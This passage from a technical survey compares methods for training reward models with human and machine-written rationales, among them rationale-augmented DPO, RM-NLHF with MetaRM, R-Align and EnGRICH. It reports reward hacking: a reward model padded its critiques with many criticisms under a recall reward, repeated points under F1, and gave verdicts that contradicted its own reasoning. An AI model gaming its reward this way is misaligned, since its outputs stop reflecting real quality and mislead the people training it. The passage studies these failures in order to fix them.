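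Part of this gain may come from shorter responses, because the judge, GPT-4o, had instructions to choose the more helpful, harmless and concise response. With rationales, the average response length fell from 2,021 to 364 on the Orca test prompts and from 2,066 to 1,299 on the UltraFeedback prompts. The preferred responses in Orca are shorter on average, and the machine-written rationales often praise them for being brief and direct. The models may have quickly learned to be brief from this repeated praise. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was only 0.8 and 1.6 points higher with rationales than with plain DPO.

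The comparison between two styles of rationale fits this reading. General rationales gave high-level reasons, such as clarity or conciseness, while detailed ones referred to specifics of the prompt and the responses. The models learned faster from general rationales, which Just and colleagues attribute to features that many pairs share. With Zephyr-7B-Beta as the starting model, training with general rationales beat plain DPO in 55% to 58% of comparisons, while training with detailed rationales only tied with it. A very detailed rationale, such as a sentence about a wrong unit, may help by steering the model away from false explanations, and a test of overall response quality after one pass through the data might not detect that benefit.

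The rationales had to be relevant to their pairs, though. A model trained on detailed rationales that had been shuffled among the pairs won fewer than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. A model trained on general rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. These extreme changes show that nonsensical rationales do harm, but not whether plausible but wrong ones do too.

The size of the model writing the rationales hardly mattered within the range they tried. Models with about 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters (Phi-3 Mini, Mistral and Llama 3) each wrote rationales for Orca, and two of these models were then trained on all three sets. Win rates against plain DPO were similar throughout, and slightly higher when a model was trained on its own rationales. By contrast, critiques from a small model made Ye and colleagues' scalar model worse at reasoning problems. The scalar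 model took the critiques as input when scoring, so a false claim could directly distort its scores. Rationale-augmented DPO uses the rationales only for training, and a familiar style may matter as much as accuracy. The lower bound suggests why, since its penalty is small when the rationales resemble what the model would have written anyway.

The experiment used no model larger than 8 billion parameters to write rationales, and it trained language models to answer prompts, so we can't tell from it how a better rationale writer would affect a reward model's judgments.

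### Missing labels are a different problem

Another way to extend a small annotated set is to have a model predict the missing labels. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on a fraction of the available labels and used it to label the remaining pairs. It kept the labels to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.8, retrained the model on the enlarged set, and repeated this process three times. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

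| Model | Share of labels used | Before self-training | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1/4 | 52.44 | 62.54 | 65.76 |
| Llama3-8B | 1/16 | 68.83 | 84.19 | 86.21 |

Self-training by He and colleagues closed about three quarters of the gap to full labelling for the smaller model and almost nine tenths for the larger one. Guessed rationales may not do as well, even though a developer can check them against real labels. He and colleagues had no such check and had to rely on the model's confidence.

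But a rationale is harder to guess than a preference. A confident model will usually guess correctly between A and B, while a rationale has thousands of possible wordings and several plausible contents. Confidence would also be a poor way to choose among rationales, because a model assigns the highest probability to stock reasons. In the sunlight example, a confidence filter would choose the rationale about brevity over the one about the wrong unit.

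Even a model trained on labelled data can amplify its own bias when it learns from its confident predictions. He and colleagues also applied their method to PairRM, a small model already trained to judge preferences, without any new labels. Its average rose from 58.03 to 70.12, but its score on the hard chat comparisons fell from 53.29 to 42.98. They attribute such drops to opposite biases in the benchmark, where longer responses tend to win the ordinary chat comparisons and simpler responses tend to win the hard ones. A model that favours one kind of response will label new pairs accordingly, then learn the same bias from its own labels.

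### A model that knows the answer can justify anything

The main objection to writing rationales with the label in view is that a capable model can defend either choice. In the sunlight comparison, it can praise A's concision if told that A won, or B's extra detail and friendly opening if told that B won. Forward reasoning at least has to commit to a standard. A reward model that always prefers brevity will be wrong on every pair where the longer response won, and training will correct it. A model that sees the label can cite brevity on one pair and thoroughness on the next, and its verdict will always match the label.

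Wang and colleagues say their consistency check removes hallucinated and uninformative rationales. Their own example of a hallucination is a rationale that describes distorted text in image B when there is none. The check can't catch this because the checker sees only the request and the rationale, not the images. The rationale already contains scores for both images and a winner on each aspect, so the checker can recover the label mostly by reading them.

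Four rationales for the sunlight pair show what different checks can detect.

| Rationale | Does it lead to the label? | Is its claim true? | Does it match the annotator's reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B is better because it gives more detail." | No | Yes | No |
| "A is better because B says the journey takes eight hours." | Yes | No | No |
| "A is better because it is shorter." | Yes | Yes | No |
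| "A is better because B gives the speed per hour." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A check on the verdict removes only the first rationale, because the second and third are spurious successes, which pass any such check by definition. A developer could remove the second by giving the checker the two responses and asking it to verify each claim. This would improve on the check in RationalRewards, but the third rationale would still pass because it makes a true statement in favour of the right response. Only evidence about this annotator's thinking can show that it wasn't her reason.

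Asking a model to judge soundness directly doesn't solve the problem either. The hand-labelled critiques showed that models judge soundness less reliably without a human rationale for comparison.

Retraining without the label offers some protection against rationales invented to fit it. If the writer praises brevity whenever the short response wins and thoroughness whenever the long one does, a reward model that sees only the pair can't predict which rationale to give. If short responses win 55% of the time, it will learn to praise brevity on about 55% of pairs. This does little harm to its verdicts beyond making them less certain, because the contradictory rationales partly cancel out. They don't cancel out when they all favor the same trait. If most of the preferred responses are polite, for example, the reward model will learn to cite politeness with confidence.

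In RationalRewards, 72% of the pairs survived the filter, which is close to how often the large model agrees with people when it has no hint (64% to 76% on the five tests). The model may have mostly ignored the hint, in which case the filter kept the pairs on which it already agreed with the label. Those rationales would reflect the model's own judgments fairly well, but the filter would have discarded the pairs from which the model had most to learn. If the hint did change the model's judgments, the filter kept more of the difficult pairs, where the label is most useful, but their rationales are the least trustworthy because they defend judgments the model wouldn't have made on its own.

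Reversing the labels would tell the two cases apart. If the model ignored the hint, roughly 28% of its rationales for the wrong labels would pass the check (fewer if it sometimes declared a tie), whereas the share would stay near 72% if it could justify anything. The test would cost a developer very little to run on a few hundred pairs, and would be worth running before training on any rationales written this way.

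### Human rationales as seeds

Including human rationales in the likelihood changes where EM starts. Suppose that training on annotated pairs about factual errors raises the probability of the wrong-unit rationale on the sunlight pair from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowers that of the brevity rationale from 0.50 to 0.30. After the model sees the label, these probabilities become 0.55 and 0.41. The label still doesn't distinguish between the two rationales, but each round of EM now strengthens both in a ratio that favours the wrong-unit rationale, which is the sound one. A modest number of human rationales could therefore affect a much larger number of machine-written ones, if the reasons people gave for some pairs resemble the reasons behind the others.

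The annotated pairs also keep their own term in the likelihood throughout training, which matters because machine-written rationales will usually outnumber human ones. At 20% coverage, four out of five rationales would be machine-written, and their patterns could gradually replace those of the annotators. Giving the annotated pairs' term more weight would slow this.

Little direct evidence shows how much such seeds help a reward model. STaR and the method of Zhou and colleagues both started from a few human explanations, but their tasks were reasoning problems and text classification. Wang and colleagues and Just and colleagues used no human rationales. Their results show that machine-written rationales can be useful without seeds, but not whether seeds would have helped. A researcher could train three versions of the rationale-writing model, on 0, 1,000 and 12,000 human rationales, use each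 to write rationales for the same label-only pairs, and compare the resulting reward models. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure, since all three writers would produce text that fits the labels. The comparison would also need human rationales that none of the writers had seen, to check whether the reward models had learned the annotators' reasons or only how to sound like them.

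## Can a model learn to score critiques where no human wrote one?

Anyone who writes a rationale for a label-only pair has to guess why the annotator chose as they did. In RM-NLHF, the generative reward model instead writes its own critiques, and a second model, MetaRM, predicts how well each one would have scored in a comparison with a human rationale. MetaRM learns from scores based on human rationales but never takes the rationales as input, so unlike a teacher that has to read them, it can work on $D_O$, which has none.

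### Scoring a critique against a human one

On annotated pairs, GPT-5 mini reads the human rationale and the generated critique and lists the key arguments in each, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response and agree on whether it is a strength or a fault. With $N_h$ human arguments, $N_g$ generated ones and $M$ matches, precision is $M/N_g$ and recall is $M/N_h$. The score is their harmonic mean, called F1:

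$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2M}{N_h + N_g}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a packing list for a winter hike. The human rationale gives two reasons for preferring response A to response B: B leaves out gloves, and A groups the items by use. The generated critique gives three: B leaves out gloves, A has a friendlier tone, and B recommends too many brands. Only the argument about gloves matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. If the critique had mentioned the grouping instead of the tone, F1 would be 0.8. Wang and colleagues convert scores above 0.5 to a process reward of 1 and all other scores to 0, so the first critique would get 0 and the second would get 1.

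When the human rationale identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, the judge counts that error as the only human argument. If the judge classifies the wrong unit in the sunlight pair as fatal, a critique that names only the unit scores 1, and a critique that adds one more key argument scores 0.67. Adding two lowers the score to 0.5, which earns no process reward, even if everything in the critique is true. This rule trains the reward model to identify the most important error, but it also rejects some thorough critiques.

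With this method, GPT-5 mini was right on 42 of the 49 hand-labelled critiques (85.7%), compared with 49.0% without a human rationale. With so few critiques, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. The researchers also used the same 49 critiques to choose among seven scoring methods and three judges, which tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Comparing all arguments instead of only the key ones lowered GPT-5 mini's correct answers from 42 to 38. The results therefore support using a human reference much more strongly than they support this particular way of using it.

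### How the reward model exploited the score

Recall alone looked even better in the hand-labelled test. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and all arguments included, it was right on 46 of the 49 critiques. But when Wang and colleagues trained with recall, the reward model learned to list a very large number of criticisms, because each one might match and none lowered the score. Training reward rose while benchmark results fell. F1 removes most of this incentive. A critique of the packing lists with ten arguments, including both human ones, has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.33.

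F1 had its own loophole, which appeared in longer runs. The reward model began repeating the same criticism, its outputs became very long, and process reward climbed while verdicts got worse. The researchers fixed this by telling the judge to check for repeated points first and give a score of 0 if it found any.

Outcome gating also prevents a model from receiving process reward for a human-sounding critique that ends in the wrong verdict. The full reward is the one given earlier, with $q$ now either 0 or 1. Without gating, the critiques at first became more similar to the human ones at the same pace as with it, but later the similarity stalled or fell.

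### Predicting the score on label-only pairs

MetaRM starts as a copy of the generative reward model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes the prompt, the two responses and a critique as input, but not the label or a human rationale. On $D_H$, it is trained by regression to minimise the squared difference between its output $\hat{M}$ and the reward the critique received. Before the main training, it is trained for three passes on eight outputs per HelpSteer3 pair.

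On $D_O$ the label still determines whether a verdict is correct, and MetaRM supplies only the bonus. Invalid formats and wrong verdicts get the same reward as before, and a correct verdict gets

$$R' = 1 + \max(0,\, \hat{M} - 1)$$

Of the four earlier outputs on the sunlight pair, two found the unit error, one praised brevity and one chose B. If $\lambda = 1$, nobody wrote a rationale for the pair, and MetaRM gives 1.7 to each critique that found the error and 1.1 to the one about brevity, the rewards are 1.7, 1.7, 1.1 and 0. The output about brevity then has an advantage of −0.03 before any division by the standard deviation, instead of the +0.25 it would get from outcome reward. MetaRM doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the conflict between the two sets, as long as it usually ranks the better critique higher.

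One feature of this design may weaken the signal on difficult pairs. A model trained on squared error predicts an average, and MetaRM's target combines two questions, whether the verdict is correct and whether the critique is good. If $p$ is its probability that the verdict is correct and $s$ its probability that a critique with a correct verdict is good, the ideal prediction is

$$\hat{M} = p\,(1 + \lambda s)$$

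With $\lambda = 1$ and $s = 0.6$, the bonus should be 0.6 once the label confirms the verdict. If MetaRM gives the verdict a 90% chance of being correct, the bonus is 0.44. At 60%, $\hat{M}$ is 0.96 and the bonus disappears. Critiques on pairs where MetaRM's verdict predictions are uncertain would therefore get little or no process reward. A version trained only on outputs with correct verdicts would avoid this, because it would only have to predict $s$.

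Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second problem. It cancels out the size of a gap, as it does on annotated pairs, and MetaRM's predictions will almost never be identical. If all eight verdicts are correct and MetaRM gives seven critiques 1.50 and one 1.47, the last one is penalised as heavily as if it had received no bonus. Rounding each bonus to all or nothing would remove such tiny differences. Wang and colleagues tried binary predictions, but these did slightly worse on average than continuous ones (0.5469 against 0.5552), so the fine distinctions seem to contain at least some information.

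### Keeping MetaRM up to date

A frozen MetaRM has learned what good critiques look like from an untrained reward model's critiques, but good critiques can look different as the reward model trains. For example, the untrained model might rarely quote a response, and usually only when it has found a real error. MetaRM would learn that quotations indicate good critiques. The reward model would then learn to quote something every time, and the frozen MetaRM would keep rewarding quotations that no longer point to an error.

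Updating MetaRM along with the reward model corrects this drift. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The reward model writes eight outputs for every pair in the batch.
2. GPT-5 mini compares the critiques on annotated pairs with the human rationales, which determines their rewards.
3. MetaRM trains on these new critiques and rewards.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the critiques on label-only pairs.
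5. The reward model trains on both sets.

The order matters because MetaRM learns from the current critiques on $D_H$ before it scores any on $D_O$. In the main experiment, a batch has 256 pairs. If about 22% of them are annotated, MetaRM trains on some 450 newly scored critiques at every step.

The researchers checked the frozen and updated versions of MetaRM against F1 scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3 validation pairs. Both started out about equally accurate, but the frozen version got steadily worse during training while the updated one stayed accurate, which is direct evidence of drift. In the experiment that hid half of the HelpSteer3 rationales, the effect on the reward model was smaller, averaged over seven benchmarks.

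| Reward on the half without rationales | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.5347 | 0.6168 |
| Outcome reward and frozen MetaRM | 0.5493 | 0.6273 |
| Outcome reward and updated MetaRM | 0.5552 | 0.6356 |
| Updated MetaRM without outcome reward | 0.5579 | 0.6143 |

The frozen version delivered more than half of the improvement on both models, although Wang and colleagues call online training essential. Online training added 0.6 and 0.8 points, mostly from a single benchmark in each case (SCAN-HPD for the 7B model and RewardBench 2 for the 8B model). Doubling the learning rate and making two passes per round lowered the 7B model's average to 0.5407. Without repeated runs, it's hard to say how much of this is noise.

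Training with MetaRM's score and no outcome reward gave the best average on the 7B model but a poor one on the 8B model. The poor result comes entirely from RewardBench 2, where the 8B model scored 0.3562 without outcome reward and 0.5196 with it. On the other six benchmarks, it averaged 0.6573 without outcome reward and 0.6549 with it. The score is therefore a good substitute for labels on most of these tests, but a developer who already has labels would risk a large drop in performance for no clear gain by leaving them out.

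The paper also reports that the updated MetaRM, with human rationales on half the pairs, did about as well as process reward from human rationales on every pair. The researchers split one dataset at random, so the label-only half had the same subjects and style as the annotated half. This is close to the easiest test of generalisation, and they warn that the result may not hold on other kinds of data.

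### The main run and its averages

The main experiment was a harder test because MetaRM, trained only on HelpSteer3 critiques, had to score critiques of safety answers, mathematical solutions and social media posts. Wang and colleagues added 127,807 label-only pairs from twelve other sources to the 36,255 annotated HelpSteer3 pairs. They trained reward models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both starting from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, for 1,200 steps.

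The published averages for the 7B model need a correction. The third version of Wang and colleagues' preprint (ICML 2026) gives the full method an average of 0.6481, which covers only the first six benchmarks. It leaves out WPB, a writing benchmark on which the model scored 0.5521, whereas the averages for the ablations include all seven. The table gives averages for the full method and the ablations, recomputed from the individual scores.

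| 7B reward model | Published average | Mean of six | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.6481 | 0.6481 | 0.6344 |
| Without process reward | 0.6158 | 0.6296 | 0.6158 |
| Without outcome gating | 0.6282 | 0.6406 | 0.6282 |
| $D_O$ also trains MetaRM | 0.6332 | 0.6479 | 0.6333 |

In a like-for-like comparison, process reward adds 1.9 points instead of the 3.2 implied by the published figures, and outcome gating adds 0.6 instead of 2.0. The untrained model averaged 0.5214, so training on labels alone accounts for about five sixths of the total improvement. The remaining gain is fairly consistent, with all seven scores rising by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. HelpSteer3 rose by 2.6 points and the other six benchmarks by 1.7 on average, so the benefit doesn't seem confined to the kind of pair that people annotated.

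The last row tests whether MetaRM also benefits from training on label-only pairs. There, a correct verdict on $D_O$ had a target of $1 + \lambda/2$ and a wrong one had a target of 0. (The paper prints these the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Wang and colleagues conclude from the published averages that MetaRM does better with HelpSteer3 alone, because its rationales already provide enough coverage. But the averages over seven benchmarks differ by 0.1 points, which is too little to support a conclusion either way. A null result wouldn't be surprising, since every correct verdict gets the same target, so MetaRM can't learn from these targets to tell a good critique from a bad one.

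At 32 billion parameters, the published average of 0.7296 does include all seven benchmarks. It is higher than the averages for RM-R1 (0.7037) and RRM (0.7009), two reward models built on the same base. But those models were trained on different data, and the ablations cover only the smaller size, so we don't know how much process reward contributed at 32B.

The gains look larger when the reward models train a language model. The researchers trained one 7B language model for 100 steps against the full method, RM-NLHF, and another against the version with outcome reward only. Four judge models then compared their answers on Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of difficult prompts. On average, the model trained against RM-NLHF won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. The margin ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3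 Pro as the judge to less than 6 with Kimi K2.5.

The two reward models differed even more clearly when choosing the best of several answers on HumanEval+, a test of 164 programming problems. The language model solved 77.1% of the problems without any selection. With two, four and eight answers to choose from, the outcome-only reward model's picks solved 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%, so a wider choice made the results slightly worse. RM-NLHF's picks solved 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. The difference on mathematics problems was much smaller, 67.6% against 66.0% with eight answers.

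All this slows training. With the 7B model, a step took 156 seconds with outcome reward and 196 with RM-NLHF, an increase of 26%. With the 32B model, it rose from 655 to 766 seconds, or 17%. These figures apply when GPT-5 mini scores critiques while the reward model is still writing others. Doing one after the other would add 85% for the 7B model and 33% for the 32B model. Over 1,200 steps on the 32 GPUs the researchers used, the 7B model needs about 13 extra hours, or some 430 GPU-hours, plus the fees for GPT-5 mini.

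### A rerun by another group

Li and colleagues ran RM-NLHF as a baseline for EnGRICH and found that it barely improved accuracy. They trained on their own data mixture, again with about a fifth of the pairs annotated, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, six of which also appear in the RM-NLHF paper.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
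| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |

A gain of 0.3 points and a loss of 0.2 are both small enough to be noise. Several things could explain the difference from the original result. Li and colleagues made a single pass over 60,000 pairs, while the original experiments ran for 1,200 steps of 256 pairs, or about 307,000 in total, and the advantage of process reward took time to appear. Li and colleagues also updated only small adapters added to a frozen model. Their Qwen3-4B ran with its thinking mode switched off, and may have had less room to improve its reasoning than a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Researchers also usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a competitor's.

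The rerun is still relevant, because a developer who adopts RM-NLHF will also use different models and a different budget. Together, the two papers suggest that MetaRM adds between zero and two points of accuracy. Its effect on the reward model's usefulness for training or selection could be larger, but only the original team has measured that.

### Methods that need a reference for every pair

Two other methods also reward critiques for agreeing with a reference, but have no model that predicts the score when the reference is missing. One is the rationale-consistency reward, which another team, Wang and colleagues, proposed in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. The other is R-Align, by Lai and colleagues. (R-Align also has a component called MetaRM, but it is a judge that reads the reference, not a predictor that works without one.)

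| Method | Reference | Score for a critique | Reward for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | Human rationale on $D_H$, none on $D_O$ | F1 above 0.5 or not; a prediction on $D_O$ | 1 plus a bonus |
| Rationale consistency | Human rationale, split into separate points | Average precision | The score itself |
| R-Align | Written or merged by Gemini 3 Pro | Accepted or rejected | 1 if accepted, otherwise 0 |

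Average precision rewards a critique for putting the human reasons first. If $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match a human point, and $I_k$ is 1 when reason $k$ itself matches and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N_h} \sum_{k} P_k\, I_k$$

In the packing-list example, a critique that gives the two human reasons first and a third reason last scores $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$. If the unmatched reason comes first, the score drops to $(1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58$. But extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score and might match a human reason, which is the same incentive that led to overlong critiques under recall. The researchers limited the number of reasons when they evaluated existing models, but not during training.

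Both methods are stricter than RM-NLHF about spurious success. An output that praises A's brevity and chooses A would get 0 on the sunlight pair, the same as an output that chooses B. But when none of the outputs gives a reason from the reference, the stricter methods give every output 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair, while RM-NLHF still rewards the correct verdicts. They are also harsher than RM-NLHF on a sound critique whose reason isn't in the reference, because they score it the same as an error. The verdict still has to be part of the reward, though. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only agreement with human reasons, their model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

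R-Align obtains references for label-only pairs by having Gemini 3 Pro explain the label. As in the rationalization approach, a model supplies the reasons, but the reward model doesn't learn to imitate them. It writes its own critique, which is graded against Gemini's explanation. A bad explanation could do more harm as a reference than as an example to imitate. If Gemini attributed the sunlight label to A's brevity, R-Align would reward critiques that praise brevity and give 0 to those that pointed out the wrong unit. A MetaRM trained on human rationales could make similar mistakes, but a sound critique would lose only its bonus if the prediction were wrong.

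Lai and colleagues trained on a mixture of HelpSteer3 and label-only datasets, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Compared with outcome reward, R-Align lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's spurious-success rate on HelpSteer3 from 46.9% to 29.2%, while accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.3%. Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the references and judged the test results, so the drop may partly reflect a better fit to Gemini's way of explaining.

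The effect on a language model trained against these reward models is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the references. Lai and colleagues measured the model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and general instructions. Before this training, the model scored 53.9.

| Reward model | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained as a reward model | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained with outcome reward | 57.6 | 59.4 |
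| Trained with R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the reward model on labels alone thus helped the language model little, and at 8B it made it slightly worse. Across the study's reward models, the language model's performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of pairs that had both a correct verdict and an accepted critique, but only 0.37 with plain accuracy on HelpSteer3. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, so the exact values mean little, but the table shows the same pattern.

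The rationale-consistency method has produced the largest reported gains in accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared it with outcome reward on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks designed to be hard to pass by relying on surface features. It raised the average score from 76.8 to 82.9 for Qwen3-14B and from 80.3 to 84.6 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they trained a language model against the larger reward model, it scored 69.1 for creative writing on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0 under outcome reward. On the other hard prompts it scored 21.2, compared with 19.1, a difference within the margin of error.

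These gains required a human rationale on every training pair, and Li and colleagues did not see comparable gains when they ran the method on their 12,000 annotated pairs. The critiques did change as intended. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other grew from 18% to 62% under outcome reward, but fell to almost zero when the reward included the human reasons.

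The improvement carried over only partly to a new subject. The team measured what share of the human reasons each model recovered, first on HelpSteer3 and then on 207 creative-writing pairs annotated by different people. On HelpSteer3, the share was 25.1% before training, 21.1% after training with outcome reward and 37.2% after training with the human reasons. The corresponding shares on creative writing were 23.9%, 16.8% and 25.3%. Training with human reasons avoided the decline that outcome reward caused on creative writing, but it gained only 1.4 points over the untrained model. A MetaRM that has learned only from HelpSteer3 might have the same limit, because updating it on $D_H$ corrects only the errors it makes on annotated pairs.

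## Can a few rationales teach criteria that carry over to other pairs?

MetaRM predicts a single number to grade each critique, which doesn't show what the critique missed. EnGRICH keeps more of what the annotators wrote. Li and colleagues turn each human rationale into a rubric, a short list of specific points that a sound critique of that pair should make. They then train a model to write rubrics for pairs that have no rationale. If those rubrics are good, 12,000 human rationales can help grade critiques on all 60,000 pairs.

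### From a rationale to a rubric

Two auxiliary models do this work, a rubric writer and a checker, together called MetaCritic. Both are small adapters on the same frozen language model that underlies the reward model, and a developer can discard both once training ends. Li and colleagues prepare them in three steps:

1. A teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human rationale in $D_H$ into a reference rubric.
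2. The rubric writer learns to produce that rubric from the prompt and the two responses, without the rationale or the label.
3. The untrained reward model writes critiques, the rubric writer supplies rubrics, and the teacher marks how each critique handles each point. The checker learns to give the same marks.

A rubric has one to five points. Each must name a response and make a checkable claim about it, and none may name an overall winner. On the sunlight pair, one point might be "Response B: gives the speed of light per hour instead of per second." The second step is the one that could turn reasons into reusable criteria. To predict this point from the pair alone, the rubric writer has to notice the error and know that people would care about it.

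The checker marks a point MATCH if the critique covers all of it correctly, MISSING if the critique omits it or covers only part of it, and INCORRECT if the critique contradicts it. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the numbers of points with each mark, the score is

$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e}, \qquad q = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Li and colleagues call this Keypoint-F1. Suppose the rubric for the two packing lists has four points: B leaves out gloves, A groups the items by use, A includes a first-aid kit, and B lists the tent twice. A critique mentions the gloves and the grouping, omits the tent, and falsely states that A has no first-aid kit. Then $m = 2$, $u = 1$ and $e = 1$, so $q = 4/7 = 0.571$. With a correct verdict and the weight $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward is 1.286. Deleting the false claim would raise $q$ to 0.667, and correcting it would raise $q$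 to 0.857. Adding the point about the tent while keeping the false claim would raise $q$ to 0.75, so a false statement lowers $q$ more than an omission does.

Unlike the F1 score in RM-NLHF, Keypoint-F1 ignores any claim that isn't about a rubric point, so a critique isn't penalized for giving a good reason that the rubric lacks. But a reward model could also list every criticism it can generate so that some match the rubric, as happened when RM-NLHF's developers trained with recall. Li and colleagues found that EnGRICH's outputs were about as long as those from other methods, but they trained for only one pass through the data, and the problem might appear in a longer run.

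### How the rubric writer keeps learning

During the main training, the reward model receives the reward given earlier, with $q$ now computed from a generated rubric on every pair. The checker stays fixed, but the rubric writer continues to train. The rubric writer produces three rubrics for each annotated pair and four for each label-only pair, and the checker applies all of them to the same eight critiques. The better a rubric's scores rank those critiques, the higher its reward. Only the first rubric for each pair affects the reward model.

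The target ranking depends on what the pair carries. On $D_O$, critiques with correct verdicts should score above critiques with wrong ones, and nothing else matters. On $D_H$, the same rule applies, but the reference rubric also ranks critiques whose verdicts are equally right or equally wrong. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all $(i, j)$ for which critique $i$ should score above critique $j$, the reward for a rubric is

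$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{P}} \log \sigma(q_i - q_j)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to critiques instead of responses. If the eight verdicts on a label-only pair are all right or all wrong, $\mathcal{P}$ is empty and the rubric writer learns nothing from the pair. Unanimously correct groups should become more common as the reward model improves, so easy label-only pairs gradually stop contributing. An annotated pair can still contribute, because the reference rubric can rank critiques within a unanimous group.

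The earlier group of eight outputs on the sunlight pair shows how much the two rankings can differ. Two outputs found the unit error and chose A, three praised A's brevity and chose A, and three chose B. We assume that the last three mention neither the unit nor the length, and we compare two rubrics with one point each. The rewards are logarithms, so values closer to zero are better.

| The rubric's only point | Reward if the pair is in $D_O$ | Reward if the pair is in $D_H$ |
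|---|---|---|
| B gives the speed of light in the wrong unit | −0.54 | −0.48 |
| A is shorter | −0.47 | −0.71 |

With only the label, the rubric about brevity does better because more of the correct outputs mention brevity. Using the human rationale reverses this, because the two critiques that found the error then rank above the three that praised brevity. On $D_O$, the rubric writer has the same weakness as a reward model trained on outcomes, since it learns to favour whatever usually accompanies a correct verdict. Starting with human rationales and continuing to train on them protects it against this.

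For each pair, the checker makes up to 32 comparisons of a critique with a rubric, and one more if a revised output replaces an old one. The checker is a local model, so a developer pays no outside provider during the main training. Li and colleagues describe the overhead as comparable to that of RM-NLHF.

### Guided revision when every verdict is wrong

When all eight outputs reach the wrong verdict, they all get a reward of 0, which gives GRPO no training signal. EnGRICH then picks one of the eight at random and gives the reward model its old critique, the rubric and the checker's marks. The reward model writes a new critique and a new verdict. If the new verdict is correct, the new output replaces the old one in the group; otherwise the group stays the same. For example, a new output with a correct verdict and a Keypoint-F1 of 0.571 gets a reward of 1.286 and an advantage of +1.125, while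 the other seven outputs each get an advantage of −0.161.

The revision prompt includes neither the label nor any statement that the old verdict was wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model that knew it had chosen wrongly could simply switch and defend the other response, as a model can when it sees the label while writing a rationale. Without that information, the model has to find a reason to switch in the rubric or the responses. It then trains on the successful revision as if it had written it from the pair alone, because it won't have a rubric when it is used.

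This doesn't rule out the model switching its verdict by luck. A rubric that lists only faults in B hints fairly strongly that A is better, and EnGRICH accepts a revision based on its verdict, even if the critique hasn't improved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show that guided revision succeeds more often than another unguided attempt. An easy way to compare them would be to give the model a ninth ordinary attempt whenever the first eight fail.

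### Results on benchmarks and in training a language model

Compared with outcome reward, EnGRICH raised the average over seven benchmarks from 65.93 to 69.22 for Qwen3-4B and from 67.44 to 70.32 for Gemma3-12B. The table gives the gain on each benchmark in points.

| Benchmark | Main subject | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Mixed, the source of the rationales | +1.90 | +1.93 |
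| RewardBench 2 | Facts, mathematics, safety, instructions | +3.14 | +4.24 |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors, with style varied | +1.31 | +2.10 |
| SCAN-HPD | Mixed | +2.88 | +3.03 |
| HREF | Instruction following | +6.38 | +2.64 |
| LitBench | Creative writing | +2.36 | +2.91 |
| WQ-Arena | Writing quality | +5.05 | +3.32 |

Every score rose, and HelpSteer3 gained less than most of the others. This gives some support to the idea that criteria carry over, but the 48,000 label-only pairs cover many of the same subjects as the benchmarks, and 6,000 of them come from LitBench's training set. EnGRICH is also a preprint from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to test it.

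The critiques moved closer to the human ones but still differ from them a great deal. Li and colleagues measured how much the critiques overlapped with the annotators' points on HelpSteer3 pairs that every compared model judged correctly. On a scale from 0 to 100, EnGRICH scored 18.18 with Qwen3-4B and 19.36 with Gemma3-12B, compared with 14.46 and 14.96 without the process reward. The measure also penalizes extra claims, so a thorough critique can score low without being wrong.

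The researchers then used the Gemma3-12B reward models to train a 4-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model ranked eight responses in a tournament that eliminated a response after two losses. Before this training, the language model scored 84.84 on IFEval, 39.63 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.24 on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2. The table shows how many points it gained or lost.

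| Test | Outcome reward | Rationale consistency | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −1.11 | −1.29 | −0.74 | +2.22 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +0.91 | +0.58 | +0.80 | +3.17 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | +3.95 | +3.63 | +4.50 | +6.19 |

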